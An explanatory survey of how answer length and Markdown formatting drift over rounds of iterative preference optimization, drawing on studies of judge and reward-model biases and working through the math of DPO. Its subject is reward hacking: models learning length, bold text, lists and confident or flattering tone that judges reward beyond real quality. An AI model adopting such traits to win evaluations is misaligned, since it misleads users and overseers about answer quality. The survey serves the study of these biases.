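# Growth in response length and formatting across rounds of iterative preference optimization

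## What is iterative preference optimization, and what drifts in it?

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had a version of Meta's Llama 2 70B write several answers to each prompt, grade them, and learn from the best and the worst. After two rounds, its average answer length had more than doubled, from 1,092 to 2,552.

Iterative preference optimization is a general name for training in which a developer has a language model write answers, has a judge compare them, trains the model to favour the preferred answers, and repeats the process with the resulting model. The method usually makes models better at following instructions. But the judge's ranking also reflects traits that have little to do with whether an answer is right or useful, such as its length, bold type, bullet points and confident tone. Over a few rounds, a mild preference for such traits can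 grow into a habit that any reader would notice.

### One round

The model being trained is called the policy because it is treated mathematically as a probability distribution over answers. Each round starts with a batch of prompts. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) used 20,000 prompts per round for three rounds. Yuan and colleagues used a separate, fixed model to generate new prompts.

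The current policy then writes several answers to each prompt, with enough randomness in the sampling that the answers differ. Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023) introduced "Iterative DPO" under that name in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, and sampled four answers per prompt. A judge scores all four. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one, the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one, and the middle two go unused. Yuan and colleagues kept this scheme, but averaged three gradings per answer because the grades varied, and threw out any prompt whose best and worst answers tied. That left 3,964 pairs for their first round and 6,942 for their second. The policy trains on the pairs, and the updated policy writes the answers for the next round.

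Recipes differ in how many answers they sample per prompt and how they number their rounds. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, sampled only two answers per prompt, so they discarded none. The numbering matters when comparing growth curves. "Iteration 1" in Yuan and colleagues is a model that has only been trained to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), so their iteration 3 has been through two rounds of preference training. Liu and colleagues' iteration 1 is already a round of preference training, though on answers from an existing dataset rather than the policy's own.

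### Who judges

People are the most direct judges, but also the most expensive. *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody* (2025), a speech-synthesis project, describes rounds of just 200 human-labeled pairs.

Most recipes use a machine instead. Xu and colleagues and Liu and colleagues used a fixed reward model, a network trained on earlier comparisons to give any answer a single score, which does not change while the policy trains. A developer can also prompt an external language model to grade the answers. Or the policy can grade itself, as in Yuan and colleagues' experiment, where the prompt set out a five-point scale and gave the fifth point to answers "without extraneous information". Length still increased, even though the prompt discouraged padding and the model's agreement with human rankings rose slightly after the first round, from 78.7% to 80.4% of pairs.

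When a problem has a known answer, as in much of mathematics, a program can check responses and pair a correct one with an incorrect one. Style then doesn't directly affect which response is preferred, although a style that is more common among correct responses can still spread.

### From comparisons to a loss

The usual starting point is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the 1950s for turning scores into the odds of winning a comparison. Suppose each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a reward $r(x,y)$, a single number for how good the answer is. The probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

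$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference in rewards counts. A difference of 1 gives the better answer a 73% chance of winning, and a difference of 0.2 gives it 55%, which is roughly what a mild bias looks like. Fitting a reward model means choosing its parameters so that this formula assigns high probability to the comparisons that the judges actually made.

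With a reward in hand, the developer wants a policy that scores well without becoming a different model altogether. The standard way to write this down is the KL-regularized objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy answers $x$ with $y$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and the policy's own answers. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen model, normally a copy of the policy from before training. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the policy's distribution differs from the reference's, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that difference is penalized. The smaller $\beta$ is, the further the policy can move from the reference to increase its reward.

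This problem has an exact solution. The best policy takes the reference's probabilities and reweights them by reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Nobody can compute it, since it runs over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues, in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), got around this by solving the equation for the reward, which gives $r(x,y) = \beta\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \log Z(x)\big]$. Put that into the Bradley-Terry formula and the awkward term cancels, because both answers share the same prompt. What remains is the DPO loss:

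$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(d_w - d_l)\big)\big], \qquad d_i = \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x).$$

The average is over the training pairs. Here $y_w$ is the chosen ("winning") answer, $y_l$ is the rejected ("losing") one, and $\theta$ denotes the parameters that training adjusts. For each of the two answers, $d$ is its log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference. When the policy starts as a copy of the reference, $d_w$ and $d_l$ are both 0 and every pair has the same loss. Training then widens the gap between them, making $y_w$ more likely relative to $y_l$ than it was under the reference.

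The quantity $\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ is called the implicit reward. A model trained with DPO can therefore also serve as a reward model. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) used it as the judge for further rounds, with no outside feedback.

The loss does not record why the judge picked $y_w$. If chosen answers tend to be longer than rejected ones, a model can lower the loss by learning to write longer answers just as well as by learning to write more accurate ones, and often more easily. Length also affects the loss because the log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, the word fragments in which a model reads and writes, so longer answers have more terms in the sum. *TELLER* (2026), a method for linking table entries to a database, lists this mixing of quality with length among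 DPO's known weaknesses.

### The moving reference

In a single run of DPO, the reference model stays fixed. Many recipes with several rounds replace it each round. In Chen and colleagues' and Liu and colleagues' versions, the latest policy is both the starting point of the next round and its frozen reference. The loss then penalizes only the distance moved in the current round, and no term measures the distance from the original model.

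Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, call this the standard setting and argue that it lets errors pass from round to round. They ran three rounds of ordinary iterative DPO on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with 10% of the preference labels flipped at random. Performance peaked after the second round and fell after the third. This result fits their argument, but it only tests random errors, which have no consistent direction. A judge's bias toward length pushes the model toward longer responses every time, which is arguably worse when the reference model is updated between rounds.

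Xu and colleagues instead restarted each iteration from the same fine-tuned model and trained it on old and new pairs together. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) defines the reference as the model at initialization, which appears to mean the reference stays fixed for the whole run. Fu and Xue's remedy is to blend the policies of all earlier rounds into the next reference.

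Response length can also change when the reference model is fixed. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained a model on mathematics problems without updating the reference model, and its answers became very short and less accurate. In their experiments on everyday chat prompts scored by a reward model, answers got longer.

### Fixed pairs, rounds and online training

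Ordinary DPO is offline, meaning it trains on one fixed set of pairs, which may come from other models. These pairs go out of date because they show the mistakes of whichever model wrote them, and after some training the policy makes different ones. Liu and colleagues found no significant gain from further passes over their first set of pairs, while fresh pairs from the updated policy kept helping. Iterative DPO therefore requires repeated generation and labelling. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) reports that iterative DPO consistently beat offline DPO, and proposes an offline substitute to avoid this extra work.

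Online reinforcement learning is at the other end. The policy generates new answers at every training step, so each step is in effect a very small round. GRPO, now a common method, samples a group of answers to one prompt, scores each, and subtracts the group's average from each score. Training then makes answers that scored above the average more likely and those below it less likely.

Lanchantin and colleagues place these methods on one scale, the number of updates $s$ between refreshes of the model that writes the answers. Offline DPO has $s = \infty$ and fully online training has $s = 1$. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, they reported that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a length-adjusted win rate of 27.3% before this training, 53.2% after offline DPO, 81.6% with a refresh every ten updates, and 83.1% with a refresh at every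 update. Refreshing every ten updates therefore gave nearly all of the improvement over offline DPO that refreshing at every update did.

Online training can also resemble training in rounds. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) describes a GRPO variant that makes 4,096 updates but generates answers in only four large batches, so it effectively trains in four rounds. The early experiments on iterative DPO therefore remain relevant to current practice, even though the loss functions have changed.

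### What to count

Length is the easiest trait to measure. Formatting takes more care, because chat models write it in Markdown, where asterisks produce bold type and hash signs produce headers. Zhang and colleagues recorded the share of answers that contained any bold text, list, emoji, exclamation mark or link, and for some purposes counted bold words and list items. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, counts the tokens, headers, bold elements and lists in each answer on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of two models. Arena's later *Sentiment Control* adds the total number of emojis and a tone label that a language model assigns.

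Raw counts of formatting rise with response length. An answer twice as long will contain about twice as many bold phrases even if the writing habit has not changed, and it is also more likely to contain at least one. Markdown density, the amount of formatting per unit of text, adjusts for length. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tracks both the presence and the density of lists and emphasis.

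Detecting stock openings, such as "Sure, here are five countries", requires a classifier or a list of patterns. Qiu and colleagues sort first and last sentences into templates. Across 18 models, they found that a model's answers to the same prompt mostly open alike, but that openings differ between models. They also traced two training pipelines and found that these conventions first appear in supervised fine-tuning, after which preference optimization strengthens some and weakens others. A study of drift therefore needs a measurement from before the first round, or it will attribute to the judge habits that the model already had.

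Hedges are the hardest to count. Searching for a fixed list of words such as "might" and "perhaps" is easy, but it misses phrases such as "1964 is what comes to mind". *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) uses a language model to extract the expressions, which catches such phrases. This method also groups confident phrases such as "I know for a fact" with hedges, so anyone using it to study overconfidence has to separate the two afterwards.

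### Characters, words and tokens

Papers report response length in words, tokens, or characters, and do not always name the unit. English prose has roughly four characters to a token and six to a word, counting the space, so comparing lengths in different units can introduce an error of a factor of four or more. Zhang and colleagues count words, and Li and colleagues count tokens. Chen and colleagues count characters, as does the AlpacaEval leaderboard, whose averages many papers quote. Liu and colleagues use tokens in their loss and the leaderboard's character average in their results. Yuan and colleagues report lengths of 1,092 and 2,552 without a unit. These are probably characters, since 2,552 tokens would be close to 2,000 words per answer.

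Units also matter when comparing settings. Chen and colleagues subtract 0.023 per character from an answer's reward, while Liu and colleagues' loss has a length coefficient of 0.02 per token. These numbers aren't interchangeable, because they apply to units of very different size and enter the training at different points. Relative growth is safer to compare than absolute length, but it still depends on the unit. Formatting marks such as asterisks and hash signs add characters and tokens but hardly any words.

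### What counts as drift

Drift here means a change in a stylistic trait that continues over rounds and that better content does not explain. A jump that stops after the first round may only be the model settling into the format its judge rewards. Better content sometimes explains added length. Li and colleagues give the example of worked reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and more accurate.

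In a neighbouring field, *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) reports training a model to describe another model's internal activity in words, using up to six rounds of DPO. The descriptions improved a great deal in the first few rounds and only slightly after that, while repetition kept growing. Improvement and drift are seldom so easy to separate in chat models. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo roughly doubled while the answers got longer, but the judge was GPT-4, which may have favoured longer answers.

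## How strongly do judges and reward models favour length and formatting?

GPT-4, the judge in Yuan and colleagues' experiment, tends to pick longer answers. People do too, but by a smaller margin. Zhang and colleagues compared the preferred and unpreferred answers in four large datasets of existing judgments. In 169,927 AlpacaEval comparisons judged by GPT-4, the preferred answers averaged 325 words and the others 239, a 36% increase. In 49,865 votes by Chatbot Arena users, the averages were 192 and 160, a 20% increase.

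These gaps do not isolate the effect of bias, because the two datasets contain different prompts and answers from different models, and a longer answer may have won because it had more useful information. How a developer asks for a judgment may also affect the gap. For the UltraFeedback dataset, GPT-4 graded each answer separately for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and the answer with the higher average grade counted as preferred. The preferred answers were only 13% longer, at 198 words against 175. Zhang and colleagues suggest that grading specific qualities leaves less room for style to affect the result.

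### Pairs that differ in one trait

To separate style from content, Zhang and colleagues collected answers with a given trait, such as bold text, and made a second version of each without it. Seven judges compared the two versions in 200 pairs per trait. A judge with no bias for or against bold text should pick the bold version about half the time. With 200 pairs, chance alone can shift that figure by about 7 points in either direction, so 55% is not evidence of bias. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each judge picked the version with the trait, counting a tie as half.

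| Judge | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link | Affirmative opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (prompted language model) | 89.5 | 75.75 | 86.75 | 80.5 | 87.25 | 88.75 |
| Skywork-Critic (language model fine-tuned as a judge) | 99.25 | 88.75 | 97.25 | 77.75 | 75 | 85 |
| Pairwise-model (compares two answers directly) | 97 | 93.5 | 70.5 | 64.25 | 84.75 | 47.75 |
| FsfairX (standard reward model) | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15 | 28.5 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
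| OffsetBias (FsfairX retrained to reduce other biases) | 77.5 | 84 | 28 | 38 | 62 | 30.5 |
| ArmoRM (scores several qualities separately) | 98 | 50.5 | 55 | 34.5 | 27 | 28.5 |
| Zephyr (DPO model, judged by its implicit reward) | 37.5 | 50 | 26.5 | 72 | 58 | 21 |

Two of the list figures are doubtful, because the paper's own breakdown of wins, ties and losses implies 71% for GPT-4 Turbo and 82% for Zephyr.

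GPT-4 Turbo favoured every trait. Its 89.5% for bold text counts each tie as half a win. It chose the bold version in 80% of pairs and the plain one in 1%, and called a tie in the other 19%, so when it had a preference, it almost always chose bold.

The reward models differ much more. Nearly all of them favour bold text, but Skywork-Critic chose the version with emojis 97% of the time and FsfairX only 15%. ArmoRM had no detectable preference for lists or emojis and penalized exclamation marks and links, but chose bold text in 98% of pairs. Swapping one reward model for another may therefore push the policy toward a different style, even if the two models recognize correct answers about equally well.

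Formatting can also make a judge favour an answer it had ranked lower. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a user asks how long a shadow a 60-metre building casts when the sun is 22 degrees above the horizon. Both answers reach the correct result, and GPT-4 ranked the more rigorous one higher. After the researchers bolded some words in the other answer, GPT-4 ranked that one first. They give two such cases but don't estimate how often this happens.

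### How little biased data it takes

Zhang and colleagues also tested how easily a reward model learns these preferences. They removed every pair containing bold text or lists from UltraFeedback and trained a reward model based on Llama 3 8B on the rest. It chose lists in 51% of test pairs and bold text in 57.5%, close to the 50% expected with no preference. They then retrained it with a small number of added pairs in which only the preferred answer had the list or bold text.

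The preference for lists rose from 51% to 71.5% when list-favouring pairs made up 0.14% of the data, to 77.5% at 0.7%, and to 79.5% at 1.4%. The full dataset had 71,600 pairs before any of these were added, so 0.7% was about 500 pairs at most. The preference for bold text was 61% with 0.14% of biased pairs and 66% with 0.35%, then jumped to 88% with 0.7%.

This setup makes a bias easier to learn because the added pairs differed only in the trait, so nothing else could explain the label, and the researchers built the test pairs the same way. Ordinary preference data is messier but can have the same effect. When Zhang and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback pairs without deleting the formatted answers or adding biased pairs, the reward model chose bold text 89% of the time and lists 92.5%. A developer who checks only the average differences between preferred and unpreferred answers could easily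 miss this problem, because UltraFeedback was the dataset in which those differences looked mild.

### The first measurements of length bias

Researchers noticed the link between reward and length before they looked at formatting. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three datasets and found correlations of 0.55 to 0.72 between the reward and the length of different answers to the same prompt. They also replaced the reward model with a formula that measured only how close an answer came to a target length. Training on this formula with PPO, an online reinforcement-learning method, gave win rates of 56%, 59% and 64% against the starting model, compared with 58%, 58% and 63% for the real reward models. Language models judged these comparisons, so a bias towards length may have raised both sets of win rates. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng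 and colleagues (2023) found weaker correlations, from about 0.18 to 0.39, in reward models trained on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers.

### Some newer reward models penalize length

Developers have since tried to remove length bias from reward models, and some have overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on grade-school mathematics problems, where a solution's length can vary widely without affecting whether it is right. They had Llama 3.1 8B attempt each problem 100 times and kept one correct and one incorrect solution for each problem, which averaged 171 and 184 words respectively. The same model then rewrote each correct solution to be much wordier without changing its answer, which raised the average to 477 words.

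Each reward model scored all three solutions. Fein and colleagues measured how often the short correct solution scored higher than the incorrect one, and how often the long correct solution did. If length doesn't affect a reward model's scores, the two rates should be the same.

The oldest of the five, a 2023 model built on DeBERTa, ranked the short correct solution above the incorrect one 49.5% of the time, which is about chance. When the correct solution was long, its accuracy rose to 83.7% because it was picking the longer text. The four newer models were less accurate with long correct solutions (56% to 71%) than with short ones (75% to 85%). Accuracy fell most for a model from the Allen Institute for AI, from 81.2% to 56.2%. Fein and colleagues point out that developers trained the newer models on data curated to remove the preference for long answers.

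A 477-word solution to a school problem is arguably worse than a 171-word one, so a somewhat lower reward is reasonable. But unless the rewriting introduced errors, the longer solution should still score higher than a wrong answer.

On RewardBench 2, a benchmark with a broad mix of prompts, the newer Llama-based Skywork model still gave longer answers higher rewards, with a correlation of 0.27, compared with 0.61 for the DeBERTa model. These figures pool answers to different prompts, and some prompts need longer answers than others. The correlation among answers to the same prompt is more relevant to iterative training, because the best and worst of those answers become the training pair. Fein and colleagues measured this correlation on AlpacaEval prompts, with 64 answers per prompt, and its absolute value averaged only 0.10 across the five models. That is far below the 0.55 or more in Singhal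 and colleagues' experiments, although those used different prompts and policies.

Another way to look for length bias is to split a benchmark by whether the better answer is the longer one. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, did this with RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. FsfairX, the standard reward model in the table above, identified the better answer 95.1% of the time when that answer was longer and 77.9% when it was shorter. INF-ORM, a newer reward model with 70 billion parameters, had almost no gap, at 96.7% and 95.7%.

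INF-ORM did much worse on RM-Bench, a benchmark designed to test whether style outweighs correctness. Its accuracy was 92.8% when the better answer also had the more elaborate style, and 52.4% when the worse answer did. A reward model can therefore look unbiased on one benchmark and score close to chance on another where the worse answers have the more elaborate style.

Splitting a benchmark by one trait can also mislead readers about which trait affects a reward model's choices. FsfairX was more accurate when the better answer had more exclamation marks (90.8%) than when it had fewer (71.1%), which would suggest a preference for them. But in Zhang and colleagues' controlled pairs, it chose the version with exclamation marks only 28.5% of the time. The most likely explanation is that, in ordinary text, answers with exclamation marks also differ in other ways, such as length.

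Confident wording is a clearer case, since all five of Fein and colleagues' models favoured it. The researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers to factual and mathematical questions. When they hedged only the correct answer, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. A hedged wrong answer ought to score higher than a direct wrong one, but on multiple-choice versions of the school mathematics problems, the four newer models preferred the hedged one less than 6% of the time. The test used one fixed phrase, so it provides little evidence about subtler hedges, but the direction was consistent on most of the questions.

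### Language models as judges

Prompted language models, the other common kind of judge, have also changed since GPT-4 Turbo. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on two sets of pairs of answers. In the first set, both answers had the same content, but only one used Markdown formatting. In the second, one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, that elaborated without adding facts. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the formatted or longer answer minus the share in which it chose the other, so 0 means no preference and 1 means the judge always chose the formatted or longer answer.

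| Judge | Preference for Markdown | Preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Four of the five models had a clear preference for Markdown, and in three of those it was much stronger than any preference for length. The length test had only 50 pairs, so Claude's −0.12 and GPT-4o's −0.04 are too close to zero to show a preference for shorter responses. GPT-4o had almost no preference for formatting, whereas GPT-4 Turbo strongly preferred it in Zhang and colleagues' test. The two tests differ in design, but the contrast is a good reason to test the specific model that will act as judge, even when an older model from the same company has already been tested.

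Soumik also tested whether the judges favoured a longer answer when the extra length added needed content. Each of 25 further pairs compared a complete answer with the same answer cut to about 40% of its length. Each of the five judges preferred the complete answer in at least 88% of cases.

Developers increasingly have a language model grade answers against a rubric, a list of specific criteria, but this can still favour longer answers even when the model applies the rubric perfectly. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a finding by Mahmoud and colleagues that, in one such setup, 90.2% of the weight in the rubrics went to things an answer should contain. Longer answers to the same prompt tended to satisfy more of these criteria, but they had no such advantage on the criteria about what an answer should leave out.

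### Which preferences people share

If people liked long, formatted answers as much as the judges do, a policy that learned to write them would only be giving people what they want. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared human and model preferences on five traits: padding, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user. They had a language model rewrite answers to strengthen one trait, then rewrite them again to remove it, so that both versions in each pair were the model's rewrites. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per trait. Four reward models and three prompted language models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) judged the same pairs.

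People and the reward models both preferred lists. They chose the list version about equally often, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of the pairs. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the majority on more than half of the pairs, because they favoured technical terms and unspecific claims that people did not. The prompted language models differed most from people on padding and vagueness. They also chose the version that flattered or agreed with the user about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Across all five traits, having more of the trait had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with those of a reward model.

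It is less clear how much people like formatting in general. In a small check with two annotators and 30 pairs, Soumik found that people chose the Markdown version 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues found a much stronger human preference for lists in a larger sample, but they used one-sentence questions, many of which may suit a list. Zhang and colleagues' Arena data falls somewhere in between. People favoured bold text and lists, though usually less than GPT-4 did, and did not share its preference for emojis and links. They favoured exclamation marks more than GPT-4 did, with the marks appearing in 18.5% of the answers people preferred and 15.8% of the others, compared with 23.3% and 21.8% for GPT-4.

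Arena users vote for longer answers, but Bharadwaj and colleagues' participants favoured padding less than the prompted models did. Longer answers on Arena often contain more information, while the padded versions were written to add words without substance, so people may mostly be voting for the content that comes with the length.

The human preference for length is also mild. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a 2025 estimate that always choosing the longer answer matches 57.1% of human votes on Chatbot Arena and 57.7% in PRISM, another collection of human ratings. This rule matched 56% to 63% of the labels in Singhal and colleagues' three datasets, only one of which contained direct human judgments of answer pairs. Yet the scores from reward models trained on those labels correlated strongly with length, as described above.

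Singhal and colleagues found a likely reason that reward models favour length by tracking one model's confidence on each training pair during training. On most pairs, it never became confident either way. Its confident correct rankings were mostly on pairs whose preferred answer was longer, and its confident mistakes were mostly on pairs whose preferred answer was shorter. Length is easy to detect, and the longer answer is preferred slightly more often than not, so a model that has difficulty learning people's other preferences can come to rely heavily on length.

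Jargon seems to follow the same pattern. In a sample of the data used to train Bharadwaj and colleagues' reward models, annotators picked the answer with jargon in 54.4% of pairs where only one answer had it. That is barely a preference, but the models trained on the full dataset favoured jargon far more often than people did.

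## Why does a mild preference add up over rounds?

Reward models exaggerate the mild preference for length in their training data, as Wang, Donoway and Murfet note in *Patterning in Practice* (2026). A policy trained on a reward model's choices can amplify that preference again in every round. The size of the effect depends on how the developer selects the training pairs, whether the reference policy is updated between rounds, how the loss treats long answers, and whether the reward model changes.

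### Selecting the best and worst answers

Suppose the policy writes $N$ answers to one prompt. Their lengths have a standard deviation of $s$ characters, and the judge's scores have a correlation of $\rho$ with length. If scores and lengths both follow normal distributions, an answer that scores $z$ standard deviations above average is, on average, $\rho s z$ characters longer than average. The best of the $N$ answers scores $m_N$ standard deviations above average, where $m_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution. The worst scores equally far below. The expected length gap between the chosen and the rejected answer is therefore

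$$\text{length gap} = 2\,\rho\, s\, m_N.$$

The table applies this to a correlation of 0.2 and a spread of 600 characters, both chosen for illustration. The last column follows from the same assumptions.

| Answers per prompt ($N$) | $m_N$ | Expected length gap (characters) | Pairs in which the chosen answer is longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 135 | 56% |
| 4 | 1.03 | 247 | 62% |
| 7 | 1.35 | 325 | 65% |
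| 16 | 1.77 | 424 | 69% |

With two answers per prompt, a correlation of 0.2 means that the longer answer wins 56% of the time, the low end of the range Singhal and colleagues found in preference datasets. With 16 answers, the same judge produces training data in which the longer answer wins 69% of the time. Sampling more answers widens the gap in quality by the same factor, so it isn't a mistake in itself, but it makes a mild bias much stronger in the data the policy learns from.

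The formula counts any link between score and length, whether the judge favors length itself or the longer answers are better. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a follow-up to Yuan and colleagues' experiment, sampled seven answers per prompt. It attributes the growth in length to the judge's bias and says that pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one leads to a "length explosion" over the rounds.

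Real gaps can be far larger than those in the table. Chen and colleagues measured a gap of 1,031 characters. With a spread of 600 characters, the correlation in the formula would have to be about 0.49 to give that gap, even with 16 answers per prompt. The gap also grows with the spread of lengths. If lengths vary more as the policy's answers get longer, the next round's pairs will differ more in length even though the judge has not changed.

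### What a moving reference does

The KL-regularized objective has a known best policy, which multiplies each answer's probability under the reference by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales. If that policy becomes the reference for the next round and the judge stays the same, the next round multiplies by the same factor again:

$$\pi_1 \propto \pi_0\, e^{r/\beta}, \qquad \pi_2 \propto \pi_1\, e^{r/\beta} \propto \pi_0\, e^{2r/\beta}, \qquad \ldots, \qquad \pi_T \propto \pi_0\, e^{Tr/\beta}.$$

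Here $\pi_0$ is the policy before the first round and $T$ is the number of rounds. The ideal result of $T$ rounds is the same as that of one round with $\beta$ divided by $T$. Three rounds at $\beta = 0.1$ are therefore equivalent to one round at about 0.033, so the penalty for moving away from the original model is a third as strong as in a single round at 0.1.

With a fixed reference, the ideal policy is proportional to $\pi_0\, e^{r/\beta}$ however many rounds the developer runs. Answers can still grow for a while because training may need several rounds to get close to this fixed target.

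Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) provide indirect support for treating extra rounds as a smaller $\beta$. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, they trained models with $\beta$ set to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, and the smaller values gave longer answers on average. Each model was trained in a separate single run rather than over successive rounds.

Dividing by $\beta$ also explains how a nearly even preference can have a large effect. Suppose an answer that is one standard deviation longer than another has a 55% chance of winning, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.2. If lengths are normally distributed, the ideal policy's average length rises by $0.2/\beta$ standard deviations per round. At $\beta = 0.1$, the value Yuan and colleagues used, the rise is two standard deviations, or 1,200 characters if the standard deviation is 600. Actual training stops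 well short of the ideal policy, so real increases should be smaller.

### Steady or accelerating growth

Whether length grows at a steady or increasing rate depends on how lengths are distributed. The average lengths from Yuan and colleagues' experiment (1,092, then 1,552, then 2,552) can illustrate this, but they don't test the theory.

If the reward rises linearly with length, the judge stays the same, and the reference moves every round, then each round multiplies the probability of every length $\ell$ by $e^{c\ell}$, where $c$ is the extra reward per character divided by $\beta$. If lengths also follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, the average length rises by $cs^2$ every round and the spread stays the same.

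A gamma distribution is probably more realistic, since it has no negative lengths and a long tail of very long answers. If the average length before the first round is $\mu_0$, the average after $T$ rounds is

$$\mu_T = \frac{\mu_0}{1 - Tx}, \qquad x = \frac{c s^2}{\mu_0}.$$

With the gamma distribution, the spread of lengths grows in proportion to the average, so each round starts with more variation and adds more length than the last. Fitting both distributions to the first step gives $x = 0.296$ for the gamma and a step of 460 for the normal.

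| Rounds of preference training | Measured | Normal distribution | Gamma distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,092 | 1,092 | 1,092 |
| 1 | 1,552 | 1,552 (fitted) | 1,552 (fitted) |
| 2 | 2,552 | 2,012 | 2,682 |
| 3 | not run | 2,472 | 9,853 |

The measured value after the second round is much closer to the gamma distribution's prediction than to the normal distribution's. But one data point isn't enough to show which distribution is right, and the calculation ignores several features of the experiment. For example, the second round had about 75% more training pairs than the first. If the normal distribution's step grew in proportion to the number of pairs, its prediction would be 2,358, which closes almost two thirds of the gap between its original prediction and the measured value.

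Yuan and colleagues also used early stopping. They saved a checkpoint every 200 steps and had Claude 2 compare each checkpoint's answers on 253 prompts with those of the previous one. Claude 2 was therefore a second judge that influenced how long each round lasted, and any preference it had for length could affect that decision. Because the model graded its own answers, its standards could also shift between rounds.

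The gamma version also fails in a fourth round, when $Tx$ would exceed 1. No ideal policy would exist then, because the reward for extra length would outweigh the rarity of very long answers under the original model. A real model would run into some other constraint first.

### When answers become equally good

Selection may favour length more strongly over time even if the judge's taste never changes. Suppose the judge's score is quality plus 0.2 times length, with length measured in standard deviations and unrelated to quality. If $q$ is the standard deviation of quality among answers to the same prompt, the correlation between score and length is

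$$\rho = \frac{0.2}{\sqrt{q^2 + 0.2^2}}.$$

As the answers become closer in quality and $q$ falls from 1 to 0.5 to 0.2, length has more influence on which one wins, and its correlation with the score rises from 0.20 to 0.37 to 0.71. With four answers per prompt and a spread of 600 characters in length, the length gap would grow from about 240 characters to 460 and then 870.

This hypothesis about what happens over rounds assumes that training makes answers to the same prompt more alike in quality but not in length. If length converges as fast as quality does, the correlation does not change.

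*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* reports that its five-point grading scale often produced ties because the answers differed so little in quality, and that more answers came close to the maximum score as training went on. To separate them, the researchers averaged 11 gradings per answer. Averaging removes random noise but not a consistent preference, so even a slight preference for length could decide the ranking among near-equal answers. However, the judge also became more generous, which would push scores toward the maximum too. A cleaner test would have a frozen judge score the answers from every round and track the correlation between score and length within each prompt.

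### What the DPO loss adds

DPO can lengthen answers a great deal even when the preference data barely favours length. Park and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on two datasets with human labels. Preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in Anthropic's dialogue data, compared with 37.9 and 35.2 in a set of Reddit summaries. The trained models' answers were on average about twice as long as those in the data, well outside its usual range.

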